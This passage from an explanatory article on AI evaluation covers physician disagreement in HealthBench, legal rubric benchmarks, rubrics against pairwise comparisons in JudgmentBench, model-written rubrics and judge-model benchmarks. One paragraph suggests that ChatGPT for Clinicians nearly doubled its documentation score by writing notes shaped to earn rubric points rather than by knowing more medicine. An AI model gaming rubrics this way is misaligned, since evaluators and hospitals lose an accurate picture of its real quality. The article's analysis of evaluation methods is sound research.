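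More than 668 of the 2,500 keys were probably right, since some of the 1,143 revisions changed only the written explanation, which doesn't affect a model's score. The keys to the unsettled questions may also be right. Among the questions that failed the first check, the reviewers could usually decide whether a biology or medicine answer was correct, and 38% of those answers were incorrect. In the humanities, social sciences and engineering, they couldn't decide about most of the answers.

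One of the corrected questions concerns speculative decoding, in which one language model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. Test-takers must give the share of the draft that is accepted when the same model does both jobs. The original answer was less than 100%, because graphics chips round numbers slightly differently in the two steps. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 100%, because in theory the two models are identical. Their answer is better if the question is about the algorithm, though an engineer who has watched it run on real chips might still prefer the original.

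Correcting the exam raised the scores of the seven models in the results table by about 8 to 12 points. On the questions where the team changed the problem or answer, scores rose by 30 to 40 points. Some of this increase may be circular, because the team used models' answers to help find and fix the errors. The models stayed in the same order, apart from a tie that the corrections broke, but the gaps between them changed. GPT-5.2 was 7 points behind Gemini 3 Pro on the original exam and 5 points behind on the corrected one.

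### How often physicians disagree

Exam questions are supposed to have one right answer, but most requests for medical advice don't, so HealthBench relies on physicians' opinions. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* describes its design. OpenAI worked with 262 physicians who have practised in 60 countries. The benchmark has 5,000 conversations, some generated by a language model and some from people trying to make models fail. A judge model applies the rubrics, which contain 48,562 different criteria in all, and the score is the points earned as a share of the maximum.

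To test that judge, OpenAI also collected verdicts from physicians. Each physician saw a conversation, a model's reply and one criterion, and decided whether the reply met the criterion. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 of these verdicts, which 186 physicians gave on 29,511 pairs of a reply and a criterion. The analysis covers 34 criteria that recur across many conversations. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the pairs.

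Although the agreement rate was 77.5%, Cohen's kappa was only about 0.36 because 77% of all verdicts were "met". That is lower than the 0.41 for the hypothetical judge that accepted most of the bad answers about warfarin.

Borgohain and Mariathas used variance decomposition to investigate where the differences come from. The method divides the variation between "met" and "not met" verdicts according to what helps to predict it. If one physician is stricter than the rest on everything, knowing who did the marking helps to predict the verdict, and the method attributes that part of the variation to the physician. It attributes variation to the criterion when some criteria are harder to satisfy than others, whoever does the marking. The remainder is variation that neither the physician nor the criterion can predict.

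| Source | Share of the variation in verdicts |
|---|---|
| Physician | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 15.8% |
| Remainder | 81.8% |

Differences between physicians account for a surprisingly small share of the variation in verdicts. A typical physician's rate of "met" verdicts is only about 7 percentage points above or below the average. Seven physicians were unusually strict or lenient, but removing their votes lowered the disagreement rate by just 0.06 points, so replacing harsh markers would do very little to reduce disagreement.

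The 81.8% includes both disagreement between physicians and real differences between replies, although Borgohain and Mariathas treat it largely as disagreement. Their statistical model has no term for the individual case, so the remainder also includes variation that arises because some replies meet a criterion and others don't, which is what the benchmark is meant to measure. A rough calculation from their figures suggests that physicians disagreeing about the same case account for about 60% of all the variation, and real differences between replies for a little over 20%.

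That 60% combines real differences of judgment with noise. Two careful physicians may read the same reply differently for good reasons, or one of them may have been tired and would have given the opposite verdict the next morning. Many verdicts on each case could help separate these causes, but 94.1% of the cases have exactly two, and no physician marked the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists re-examined breast biopsies they had earlier called atypical and repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. If physicians marking chatbot replies are similarly inconsistent, a good part of the disagreement is noise.

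### Missing context and medical uncertainty

One might expect physicians to disagree most where medicine itself has no clear answer. HealthBench allows a test of this, because a separate group process had already sorted some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contain. In some, the uncertainty was reducible: the user had left out something important or phrased the question ambiguously. In others it was irreducible, because the medical evidence doesn't settle the matter. Borgohain and Mariathas compared disagreement across 8,526 cases from these conversations:

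| Kind of uncertainty | Cases on which physicians disagreed |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Irreducible only | 13.4% |
| Any reducible | 28.0% |

The odds of disagreement (the chance of disagreement divided by the chance of no disagreement) were 2.55 times as high for conversations with missing or unclear information as for those without uncertainty, at 28.0 to 72.0 compared with 13.2 to 86.8. Irreducible uncertainty made no visible difference, with a ratio of 1.01, though the margin of error (0.82 to 1.25) is consistent with a small effect.

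A plausible explanation is that physicians know when the evidence is weak and agree that a good reply should admit it. But when the patient hasn't said which other drugs she takes, each physician has to guess. One imagines a healthy woman and passes the reply about ibuprofen, while another fails it because she might be taking warfarin.

The kind of uncertainty explains only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement, so most of the variation has some other cause. Even this small effect may come partly from what the physicians had to judge, rather than from information missing from the patient's account. Criteria about whether the model asked for more information produced the most disagreement of any type, 30.0%, and they probably appear more often in conversations where information is missing.

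Borgohain and Mariathas recommend filling such gaps when writing the test. This should make the verdicts more consistent but the test less realistic, since patients often leave things out and a good doctor asks about them. It might be better to keep the question incomplete and tell the markers, but not the model, what the missing facts are. The markers could then judge whether the model asked for the right information.

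### What to do with a split verdict

The usual remedy for disagreement is a majority vote. It takes little effort and works well when the minority has made a mistake, but it works badly on cases that divide the whole profession. Suppose that 60% of all physicians would pass a certain reply. A panel of three will pass it about 65% of the time and fail it otherwise, depending on who is on the panel, and the dataset will record either result as the truth. With only two markers, as in most of HealthBench, a split leaves no majority.

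Experts can instead discuss the case until they agree. Discussion helps catch oversights. For example, a physician who missed the word "warfarin" will change her verdict when a colleague points it out. But discussion takes more time, and the group may give in to its most senior or stubborn member rather than to the best argument. The final label also doesn't show whether anyone objected.

The alternative is to keep the spread of verdicts, recording, for example, six passes and four fails. Borgohain and Mariathas favour this because it distinguishes a model that got the answer wrong from one that sided with a minority of physicians. The drawback is that it requires many experts, since two verdicts give almost no information about the spread. A less demanding version is to report scores separately for agreed and disputed cases. Zhai and colleagues did something similar when they published their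 689 unsettled questions as a separate set without forcing an answer to them.

When experts disagree about a fact, such as whether two drugs interact, discussion makes sense because whoever is wrong can find out. If they disagree on a matter of judgement, it seems better to keep the range of their answers, since choosing a single one would mean marking the model wrong for agreeing with some of the experts.

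### The ceiling for judge models

Disagreement among experts also limits how well a judge model can score, because testers compare its verdicts with the experts' verdicts. If each HealthBench case had two physicians and testers compared the judge with one of them at random, a perfect judge could match that physician every time on the 77.5% of cases where the two agree. On the other 22.5%, its verdict would match one physician and contradict the other, so it would agree with the chosen physician half the time on average. Its average agreement therefore can't exceed about 89%. The practical limit is lower, because some of the pairs agreed only by luck.

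A judge model could agree with physicians more often than physicians agree with each other without having better medical judgment. Borgohain and Mariathas mention a study in which a panel of judge models scored slightly higher than clinicians on a measure of agreement, 0.47 against 0.43. They think the models were probably just more consistent.

HealthBench's original judge, GPT-4.1, scored 0.709 on macro F1, which gives equal weight to identifying met and unmet criteria. Physicians scored between 0.57 and 0.73 when compared with other physicians, depending on the theme of the conversation. Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that the judge's score mostly reflects the limits of the labels. They may be right, but a judge model and a physician can get the same score while making different errors. Physicians tend to disagree about borderline replies, while a judge model might handle those well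 but occasionally miss an obvious danger. Testers can check for this by scoring the judge separately on cases where several physicians agree, because disputed labels can't explain its errors there.

### HealthBench Professional

In April 2026 OpenAI released HealthBench Professional, a harder benchmark about questions that clinicians ask. The company started from 15,079 conversations between physicians and its models, and kept 525. Its process for settling the standard is stricter than a vote. According to OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), a review of OpenAI's paper, at least three physicians handle every task:

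1. One physician writes the conversation and the rubric, and rates the model's reply from 1 to 7.
2. Another independently reviews how realistic and difficult the task is, and whether the rubric is any good.
3. A final stage of adjudication resolves ambiguities and confirms that the content is medically accurate and relevant.

Each criterion is worth between minus 10 and plus 10 points, with negative points for unsafe behaviour. Replies longer than 2,000 characters lose 1.47 points for every additional 500 characters, because a model could otherwise collect points by mentioning everything. The judge is a newer model, GPT-5.4, and changing the judge can alter scores by itself.

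This procedure should catch rubrics that are wrong or eccentric. It does less to reduce the disagreement in the original HealthBench, where physicians given the same criterion differed over whether a reply met it. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the choice of criterion explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in disagreement. Better wording would help slightly, but three physicians who approve a rubric can still apply it differently.

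OpenAI also asked physicians to answer the questions themselves. Each worked within their own specialty, with unlimited time and web access but no AI. They scored 43.7 out of 100. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports 48.1 for GPT-5.4 and 59.0 for the same model inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, which OpenAI launched with the benchmark. The Decoder and *MDIA* (2026), which tests a diagnostic system on the same tasks, both point to OpenAI's conflict of interest. However, OpenAI deliberately included extra conversations that its own models had handled badly, which probably made the test harder for them than for competitors' models.

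Specialists with unlimited time earned surprisingly few points, less than half of those available, on rubrics that other physicians wrote. This is partly because the cases were hard, since about a third of the tasks came from physicians deliberately looking for the models' weaknesses. But the specialists scored lowest, at 32.1, on writing and documentation, which is routine work for them. Plain GPT-5.4 scored 34.6 on those tasks, and the version in ChatGPT for Clinicians scored 64.1. Both versions use the same underlying model, so greater medical knowledge can't explain a score nearly twice as high. The clinical version probably wrote notes with the contents and layout that earn points under the rubrics. A hospital would have to decide whether it wants its notes written that way before treating the 64.1 as a sign of better work.

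## Scoring by checklist or by comparison

For HealthBench, physicians list in advance what a good reply should contain, while experts for GDPval compare finished pieces of work and choose the better one. Both methods turn professional opinion into numbers, but they can rank the same answers differently.

### How a rubric score works

The rubric for the warfarin question offers ten points in all, five of them for the warning against ibuprofen, and takes away five if the answer tells the patient to stop taking warfarin. The usual formula is:

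score = (points earned − penalties) / positive points available

| Answer | Earned | Penalties | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns her and suggests paracetamol | 8 | 0 | 80% |
| Warns her, suggests paracetamol, names signs of bleeding, and tells her to stop warfarin | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| Warns her and adds nothing else | 5 | 0 | 50% |
| Only tells her to stop warfarin | 0 | 5 | −50% |

Penalties don't count towards the points available, so a score can fall below zero. The second and third answers tie at 50%, although one is dangerous and the other is only incomplete. A larger penalty would separate them, but the formula doesn't determine its size, so someone has to choose it.

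### Two sets of legal rubrics

*PLAWBENCH* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has 850 questions on Chinese law and about 12,500 rubric items. Legal experts spent about three hours on average preparing each question. In 60 of the questions, a client tells a muddled story and leaves out important facts, and the model earns points for asking about those facts. In another 40, the model writes a legal document. In the other 750, it analyses a case and is scored separately on the conclusion, the facts, the reasoning and the statutes. It earns the points for reasoning only if its steps are in a correct logical order.

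In one published example, a couple divorced on paper, went on living together and then won the lottery. A judge without the rubric gave a model's answer 76.5 points out of 80, and a judge with the rubric gave it 49. Shi and colleagues use the example to show that a rubric exposes flawed reasoning, but only 6 of the 31 lost points were for reasoning. The answer lost 15 for statutes and 10 for facts, and it got full marks for its conclusion.

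The weights also affect the final ranking. The overall score weights consultation, case analysis and drafting 2:5:3, so the 40 drafting questions count for 30% of it. GPT-5.2 came first of 24 models with 69.7%. If every question had counted equally, Claude Opus 4.5 would have beaten it, 67.8% to 67.4%.

To choose a judge model, Shi and colleagues took at least 10% of the questions from each legal domain and had three legal experts grade each response. They then calculated the correlation between the experts' scores and those of each of three candidate models. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

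| Candidate judge | Case analysis | Drafting | Consultation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 0.809 | 0.715 | 0.861 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.814 | 0.710 | 0.469 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.614 | 0.749 | 0.847 |

They chose Gemini 3.0 Pro. It was the best of the three only on consultation, but the choice was reasonable because each of the others had a clear weakness. However, correlation doesn't show whether a judge scores too generously, since one that gave every answer ten points too many would still have a perfect correlation of 1.

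In *LEXRUBRIC*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) object that PLawBench's rubric items often combine several requirements, which makes them harder for a judge to apply. Their own benchmark, also on Chinese law, has 649 instances and 12,337 criteria. Each criterion is meant to test one thing, has a yes-or-no answer and is worth between −10 and +10 points. Legal experts annotated 872 questions at a cost of about $154,000, or roughly $177 per question.

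The researchers then scored answers from a large, a medium and a small Qwen model. They revised the rubric if the scores barely differed or didn't follow the expected order, and dropped questions that still didn't separate the models. This method produces rubrics that distinguish well between models, but it assumes that the larger model usually gives the better answer.

Criteria that test only one requirement are hard to write. In one LexRubric example, the owner of a car has mortgaged it to B and later pledged it to C, and a repairer, D, is holding it until someone pays the repair bill. The model correctly says that D gets paid first, then B, then C. It earns 8 points for putting D first, 8 for putting B ahead of C, and 10 for stating the whole order, so it gets credit for the same conclusion twice. Another criterion requires the model to cite Article 456 of the Civil Code and state that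 D's claim outranks the others. The model earns nothing on this criterion because it stated the rule without the article number. Chen and colleagues' own guidelines forbid combining requirements in this way.

The two benchmarks also rank the models differently. GPT-5.2 came first on PLawBench but 14th of 18 on LexRubric, behind Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V3.2, which had both ranked below it on PLawBench. The questions, model settings and rubrics all differ, and any of them could explain the change. LexRubric's use of a Qwen model as judge probably doesn't explain it, since Chen and colleagues got almost the same ranking with GPT-5 as judge.

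### How comparisons become scores

Suppose ten lawyers compare three answers, A, B and C, in pairs. A beats B in 7 of 10 comparisons, B beats C in 7 of 10, and A beats C in 8 of 10.

The usual way to turn such results into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer a strength, s. The probability that answer i beats answer j depends only on the difference between their strengths:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j)))

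Equal strengths give each answer a 50% chance of winning, a lead of 1 gives the stronger answer 73%, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make the observed results most likely. For these three answers, the strengths are 0.76 for A, 0 for B and −0.76 for C. The model predicts that A beats B 68% of the time, B beats C 68% of the time, and A beats C 82% of the time. These predictions are close to the actual votes, and each answer's expected number of wins matches its real total (15 for A, 10 for B and 5 for C). Elo ratings use the same curve on a different scale, where a lead of 1 is about 174 points.

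Only the differences between strengths matter, so adding 5 to every strength would change nothing. The strengths can't show whether the answers are good, so A might be the best of three poor memos. The model also assumes that all the answers can be ranked on a single scale. If A usually beat B, B usually beat C and C usually beat A, by the same margin each time, all three would get a strength of 0 and the scores wouldn't show the cycle.

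### JudgmentBench

*JUDGMENTBENCH* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods with the same pool of lawyers on the same tasks. Harvey, the legal AI company, supplied 30 tasks and their rubrics from its private benchmark. Typical tasks are summarising a credit agreement or drafting counterarguments to a brief. The 51 lawyers had a median of 10 years' experience. Eleven came from two large US law firms and 40 from the data company Snorkel AI.

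The researchers needed answers whose quality ranking didn't depend on either scoring method. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write answers at three levels by instructing it to be "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" in depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, judgement and nuance. They generated 50 answers to each task at each level, so two lawyers rarely saw the same text.

Each lawyer alternated between the methods, scoring an answer from each level with the rubric on one task and comparing the three possible pairs on the next. This produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

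| | Comparisons | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Single judgements that matched the intended order | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Rank correlation with the intended order, after pooling | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Tasks with "excellent" above "good" | 25 of 30 | 16 of 30 |
| Tasks with "good" above "intermediate" | 28 of 30 | 18 of 30 |
| Tasks with "excellent" above "intermediate" | 29 of 30 | 17 of 30 |
| Median time per judgement | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

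On the percentage in the first row, where random guessing would score 50%, comparisons scored 12.7 percentage points higher than checklists (95% confidence interval 6.7 to 18.6). The rank correlation measures how closely the order of the three levels on each task, based on all the lawyers' pooled judgements, matches the intended order. It is 1 if the two orders are the same and −1 if they are reversed.

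Pooling comparisons that each have a 66.9% chance of matching the intended order can produce a rank correlation of 0.908 because random errors cancel out. There were 90 pairs of levels, three for each task, with an average of 17 comparisons per pair. If 17 lawyers each have a 66.9% chance of choosing the intended answer, and their errors are independent, a majority will choose it about 93% of the time. The pooled comparisons actually put 82 of the 90 pairs (91%) in the intended order.

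The lawyers' errors seem to have been close to independent. Two lawyers comparing the same levels on the same task agreed 55.3% of the time, close to the 55.7% expected if their judgements were independent and their success rate were the same.

Pooling helped the rubrics much less. The same calculation for a success rate of 54.2% gives about 64%, but the pooled rubric scores put only 57% of pairs in the intended order. Adding lawyers brings the average closer to whatever the rubric rewards, which can't fix the ordering if the rubric doesn't reward what separates the three levels.

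Most individual criteria didn't separate "excellent" answers from "intermediate" ones when Yang and colleagues compared them. On a given criterion, the two got equal points 75.4% of the time. The excellent answers got more points 14.1% of the time and fewer 10.5%.

The large gap between 0.908 and 0.150 matters for a benchmark that pools many judgements, but for a partner who has one colleague compare two drafts once, the difference is between 67% and 54%.

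### Did the lawyers just prefer longer answers?

The most serious objection to the result concerns length. The answer from the higher level was longer in 99.3% of the comparisons, and "excellent" answers were typically about twice as long as "intermediate" ones. Always picking the longer answer would have matched the intended order far better than the lawyers' choices did.

Yang and colleagues therefore ran a follow-up with 12 of the original lawyers and 300 comparisons. They kept each "excellent" answer and had Claude rewrite the weaker one, which had been shorter, to be longer by the same margin. For example, if the "excellent" answer had 2,000 words and the weaker one had 1,000, the rewritten one would have about 3,000. The lawyers preferred the "excellent" answer 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3% with the original answers.

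To estimate how much of the original preference went with length, the researchers split it into a length part, L, and a remainder, Q:

before: 0.5 + Q + L = 0.703

after: 0.5 + Q − L = 0.437

Solving these gives L = 0.133 and Q = 0.070, so length accounts for about 66% of the original 20-point advantage over chance. This assumes that being longer helps the "excellent" answer exactly as much as being shorter hurts it, and that rewriting the weaker answer changed nothing else that mattered. The 95% confidence interval is also wide, from about 44% to 94%.

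With length balanced, the same model predicts that lawyers would prefer the "excellent" answer 57% of the time. That is close to the rubrics' 54.2%, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because a longer answer also has more chances to satisfy a rubric's criteria, and nobody repeated the rubric scoring with the lengths reversed.

The 66% may not be bias either. Careful legal work covers exceptions and edge cases, which takes space, and a weaker answer may really improve when the model can use three times as many words. But lawyers who spend under two minutes on a comparison may well use length as a shortcut. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, so it is strong evidence that comparisons recovered the intended order, but much weaker evidence that they ranked the answers by quality.

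### Other objections

The quality levels were artificial because Claude raised or lowered all six qualities together, whereas a real memo might be thorough but unclear. Yang and colleagues also tested answers that were stronger in some qualities than in others. GPT-5.4 again matched the intended order more often by comparison (58%) than by rubric (45%), but no lawyers took part in that test.

It is also uncertain to what extent the "excellent" answers were better than the "good" ones. A lawyer with over 30 years' experience reviewed the approach, and GPT-5.4 preferred "excellent" to "good" in 69 of 100 pairs. The GPT-5.4 check was itself a pairwise comparison, so it could share any biases of that method.

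The lawyers' results give some reason to doubt the intended order. Those with up to three years' experience chose the intended answer in 74.6% of comparisons, while those with 20 or more years chose it in 55.7%. The groups are small (three and seven people), and the senior lawyers may have taken less care. Or they may have been less impressed by a long document. If so, some of the "errors" were good judgement, and a rubric that failed to reproduce the intended order wasn't necessarily wrong.

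Yang and colleagues tested only one set of rubrics, from Harvey, with between two and 26 criteria per task. Two criteria can hardly separate three levels of quality, and better rubrics might have done much better. In *Beyond Score Prediction* (2026), a study of feedback on essays, GPT-5.5 agreed with experts on 78.7% of pairs when it compared the two pieces of feedback directly, and on more when it scored each piece on yes-or-no items written for that essay. The advantage of comparisons in JudgmentBench may therefore reflect weaknesses in Harvey's rubrics as much as weaknesses in rubrics generally.

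Penalties had a large effect on the scores given by one judge, GPT-5.4. It gave "intermediate", "good" and "excellent" answers an average of 9.4, 9.9 and 10.3 positive points, which is the intended order. But the penalties also grew, from 1.9 to 2.3 to 3.0, which left net scores of 7.5, 7.6 and 7.3. Without penalties, GPT-5.4 put "excellent" above "intermediate" in 83% of tasks, up from 37%. For the human lawyers, removing penalties raised this share only from 57% to 63%.

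Longer answers have more room for errors and irrelevant material, and GPT-5.4 may have been right to deduct points for them. A benchmark should report the positive points and the penalties separately, so that readers can see when the two lead to different conclusions.

All eight judge models in the study matched the intended order more often with comparisons than with rubrics. Claude Opus 4.8 matched it in 89% of comparisons, while the lawyers matched it in 66.9%. The longer answer was nearly always the one intended to rank higher, so the model's higher rate could reflect better judgment of legal work or a stronger bias toward long answers.

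### Choosing a method

Comparisons suit ranking, particularly when good work is hard to describe in advance. A lawyer can often tell which of two briefs is more persuasive, even if they couldn't have listed the criteria beforehand.

Rubrics are better for diagnosis. On LexRubric, Kimi K2.6 came first overall with 75.2% but got only 42.6% on ethics and safety, which includes avoiding misleading or overconfident advice. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came sixth overall and got 72.7% there. A firm that advises the public would want to know this, and a list of wins and losses wouldn't tell it. (Only 500 of the 12,337 criteria concern ethics and safety, so these figures are less reliable than the overall scores.)

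Rubrics also make scores possible to audit. If a developer disputes a score, someone can find the criterion responsible and check it against the answer. A comparison may record only that a lawyer preferred the other document, without a reason that anyone could check.

The saving in time depends on the number of answers. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that k answers need only k rubric scores but up to k(k − 1)/2 comparisons. Three answers need three of each, which is why comparisons were so much faster in JudgmentBench. At the lawyers' median speeds, the two methods take about the same time for six answers, at 28 or 29 minutes. For 24 models, the number on PLawBench, scoring one question would take just under two hours with a rubric and nearly nine hours with every possible comparison. The Bradley–Terry model can work from a sample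 of the pairs, which takes less time but makes the estimated strengths less certain. These times don't include writing the rubric.

Yang and colleagues suggest combining the methods by giving experts a rubric as a guide while they compare answers, without adding up the points. This might stop experts from overlooking a missing clause while letting them decide how much it matters, but the study didn't test this approach.

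### Rubrics written by models

Having a language model write the rubrics could reduce the cost of $177 a question. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works on 1,147 pairs of answers to requests about coding, science, safety and general topics. Seven judge models chose the better answer in each pair without a rubric, with a rubric they had written themselves, and with one written by people. The judges' accuracy was 22 to 28 percentage points higher with the human rubrics than with their own. GPT-5.1, for example, was right 51.5% of the time without a rubric, 54.6% with its own and 82.9% with a human one.

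In one pair, the user asks what the savings will be on 120,000 over 30 years but gives no interest rate. The human rubric rewards an answer that asks for the rate, as a tax or financial adviser would have to. The model's rubric rewards correct arithmetic, so it scores an answer higher if it assumes 3% and calculates a figure.

Using more computing power to generate extra rubrics per question, or to have the model revise its rubric, barely changed accuracy. Zhang and colleagues chose pairs that tend to mislead judges, such as those in which the worse answer is longer or better formatted, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary pairs.

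The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) warns that a poor model-written rubric can be worse than none. That may be true of particular questions, but all seven of Zhang and colleagues' judges did better on average with their own rubrics than with no rubric, by 2 to 19 points.

More elaborate methods do somewhat better. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) has a model draft five rubrics and keeps the one that best separates a strong model's answers from a weak model's. It then adds criteria for missing requirements and removes criteria that weak or evasive answers can satisfy. The researchers tested the method by ranking eight models' answers to each task, once with the generated rubric and once with an expert's. The average rank correlation over four benchmarks was 0.43, with a high of 0.52 for finance and law but only 0.39 for health. This was the best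 of the six methods they tried, but it still leaves a lot of disagreement with the experts, and they recommend that human experts always review the rubrics.

The remaining disagreement matters more for some purposes than for others. In *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Terra edit its own answers to 105 HealthBench questions so that they failed every criterion in a generated rubric. The edited answers also lost 55% to 70% of the physicians' criteria that the originals had met. When the model instead edited the original answers to meet every generated criterion, rubrics from Claude Opus 5 led to a gain of only 11% of the physicians' criteria that the originals had missed, and rubrics from two other models led to no clear gain.

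So a hospital can use a generated rubric to detect that an update has made its chatbot worse, but a developer who trains a model to satisfy one may gain little that physicians value. This is probably because a model can produce the obvious requirements, which good answers already meet, but not the less obvious ones that experts add. *Rubric Spans are Label Representations* (2026) describes a similar problem in marking students' short answers. On one science task, the teachers' rubric was based on the number and variety of scientific questions a student asked, while the generated rubric was based on depth of understanding and particular biological concepts. Both are sensible ways to mark, but only the people who set the task knew what it was meant to test.

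## How judge models are tested

Testing a real judge works much like marking the 100 invented warfarin answers. Researchers collect answers, preferably of mixed quality, and get a trusted label for each. They show the judge the answers without the labels, along with whatever it would normally have, such as the question, a rubric or a reference answer. Then they compare its verdicts with the labels.

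Obtaining the labels is the hard part of testing a judge model. Some labels can be proved correct, but a test that uses only these is limited to questions with a right answer. For open-ended work, qualified people have to supply the labels, and they may disagree.

### Pairs with one provably wrong answer

*JudgeBench*, from 2024, takes its labels from answer keys. It uses hard questions that a program can mark: university-level multiple choice, logic puzzles, competition maths and coding problems. GPT-4o answered each question several times, and the benchmark keeps only those the model got right on some attempts and wrong on others. Each of its 350 pairs contains a right and a wrong answer to the same question. Because one model wrote both answers, differences in style give the judge little help, and the wrong answers are real mistakes by a strong model.

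Each judge sees every pair twice, with the order swapped. It gets credit if it picks the right answer both times, or picks it once and calls a tie the other time. A judge that tossed a coin each time would therefore score 25%, not 50%, and one that always preferred the first answer would score zero. GPT-4o's 57% was thus well above chance, though it is usually described as barely better than guessing. The rule also helps explain how PandaLM, a small model trained specially for judging, could score only 13%.

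Judging was about as hard as answering. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64.6% of the questions and judged 64.3% of the pairs correctly, and GPT-4o's two scores were also within about two points of each other. But GPT-4o was better at judging maths than at doing it, and worse at judging code than at writing it. Still, a model that doesn't know how warfarin interacts with other drugs will probably be a poor judge of advice about it, unless someone gives it the standard to judge by.

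The pairs are also unfair to the model that wrote them. When the designers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write a second set, its accuracy as a judge fell to 44.8%. A judge benchmark built this way should therefore use answers written by a model that isn't being tested as a judge.

OpenAI's later o3-mini scored 80.9% on the original pairs and got all 42 coding pairs right, so JudgeBench is now mostly of historical interest. Newer benchmarks test how well models judge agents. In *AJ-Bench* (2026), the judge can use tools to inspect the agent's work, for example by opening the file the agent was supposed to edit. *AJ-Bench* has 155 tasks in search, data systems and graphical interfaces. Its labels come from automatic checks of the environment's final state, which people then verified.

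### Judging an agent's plan

*AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on the narrower task of deciding whether a model has called the right software tools in the right order. Each of its 3,808 synthetic workflows has an easy, a medium and a hard version of the user's request, and the hard versions are vaguer. Five models planned the tool calls and six judges marked the plans, sometimes with a reference plan and sometimes without.

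In one workflow, a user asks whether a purchase of $184.73 is unusual given their normal spending. The reference plan checks the time of the purchase, then the amount, and then combines the results. A program compares each model's plan with the reference and gives separate marks for the choice of tools, their inputs, their order and how much of the request they cover. The judge model gives each of the same four things a mark of 0, 0.5 or 1. Its "alignment" is 100% minus the average gap between its marks and the program's.

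Agreement with the program is an imperfect measure of whether a judge model's marks are right. On the purchase question, one model checked the amount before the time, though the order doesn't affect the result. The program gave the model 0.33 for order, while the judge QwQ-32B gave it full marks, which seems fairer. A human annotator reviewed 480 of the program's marks and agreed with 92.7% of them.

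Verma and colleagues report that, on hard requests without a reference plan, all six judges had an average alignment between 77% and 82%, whatever their size. They call this a structural ceiling. Individual results varied more, from 69% to 85%, depending on whose plans the judges were marking. For comparison, a judge that gave every plan full marks would have an alignment equal to the average mark the plans deserved.

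| Model that wrote the plans | Alignment from always giving full marks | Six judges, hard requests, no reference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 84.5% | 83.3–84.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 80.0% | 81.1–81.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% | 75.9–79.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.9% | 78.4–81.2% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 65.5% | 69.0–73.3% |

Differences of about a point mean little, because the two columns may average the workflows slightly differently. But the judges did no better than a judge that approves everything on the plans from Llama-3.3-70B, and barely better on those from Qwen3-32B, so an alignment of 84% is less impressive than it sounds. The judges' instructions told them to start from full marks, which encouraged them to approve too readily. Starting from half marks instead raised alignment by 4.1 points on the plans from Llama-3.1-8B and 5.6 points on those from SmolLM3-3B, the two smallest planners, but by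 no more than one point on the others. Averaging all six judges did not beat the best single judge, so they were apparently missing the same errors.

Showing the judge the reference plan improved alignment for QwQ-32B and GPT-OSS-120B, but lowered it by 1.5 points for GPT-5.4 and by 3.9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The drops are unexpected, since the program marks against the same plan. In one case, a user asks how fast bacteria are growing in a cheese, what temperature would keep it safe for 120 hours, and what its shelf life would be at that temperature. The model's plan leaves out the shelf life. Without the reference, Gemini gave the order of the steps half marks. With the reference, which includes the missing step, it gave full marks and called the sequence logical.

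Verma and colleagues call this over-anchoring, meaning that the judge relies on the reference instead of checking the plan. Their control experiment, which gave the judges a reference plan from an unrelated workflow, points to a slightly different explanation. On hard requests, Gemini's alignment was 78.9% with the right reference, 78.9% with the wrong one and 84.6% with none. If Gemini had been comparing each plan with the reference, the wrong one should have made it fail nearly every plan, because the tools wouldn't match. It seems more likely that the reference's contents had little effect, and that the presence of a reference, or the different instructions that came with it, changed how Gemini marked. QwQ-32B marked almost exactly the same with the wrong reference as with none.

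Reference solutions can help a judge, as they clearly did when GPT-4 marked maths in MT-Bench. But unlike a maths question, a tool plan or a legal memo can have several right answers. An easy way to test whether a judge is using its reference is to replace it with a wrong one.

The largest gain came from the format of the marking instructions. For one combination of judge and planner, a rubric with separate marks for each of the four qualities improved alignment by 4.8 to 6.5 points over a free-form prompt. The gain was smaller for a second combination, and alignment fell by 0.8 points on hard requests. Having QwQ-32B reason before marking made almost no difference.

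### Expert labels on open-ended work

No one can write a program that recognises a good investment memo, so *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) relied on 38 professionals. They wrote 80 tasks in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting, with roughly 15 to 60 criteria for each, and spent 10 to 20 hours on every task. They then marked whether answers from o3, Grok 4 and DeepSeek R1 met each criterion, which produced 7,347 labelled pairs of an answer and a criterion.

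Other experts marked 1,127 of the pairs again, and agreement was very high, with a kappa of 0.91 (in a version for more than two raters), compared with about 0.36 for physicians marking HealthBench replies. This is probably because ProfBench's criteria are so specific. For example, one criterion for a memo on a fund that finances vaccination is whether the memo mentions that breaching the fund's liquidity policy could hurt its credit rating. Most careful readers could check that, but deciding that the point belonged in the memo took professional judgement. The benchmark therefore tests whether a judge model, which doesn't see the original task, can apply an expert's criteria, and it gives little evidence of whether the model could have thought of them.

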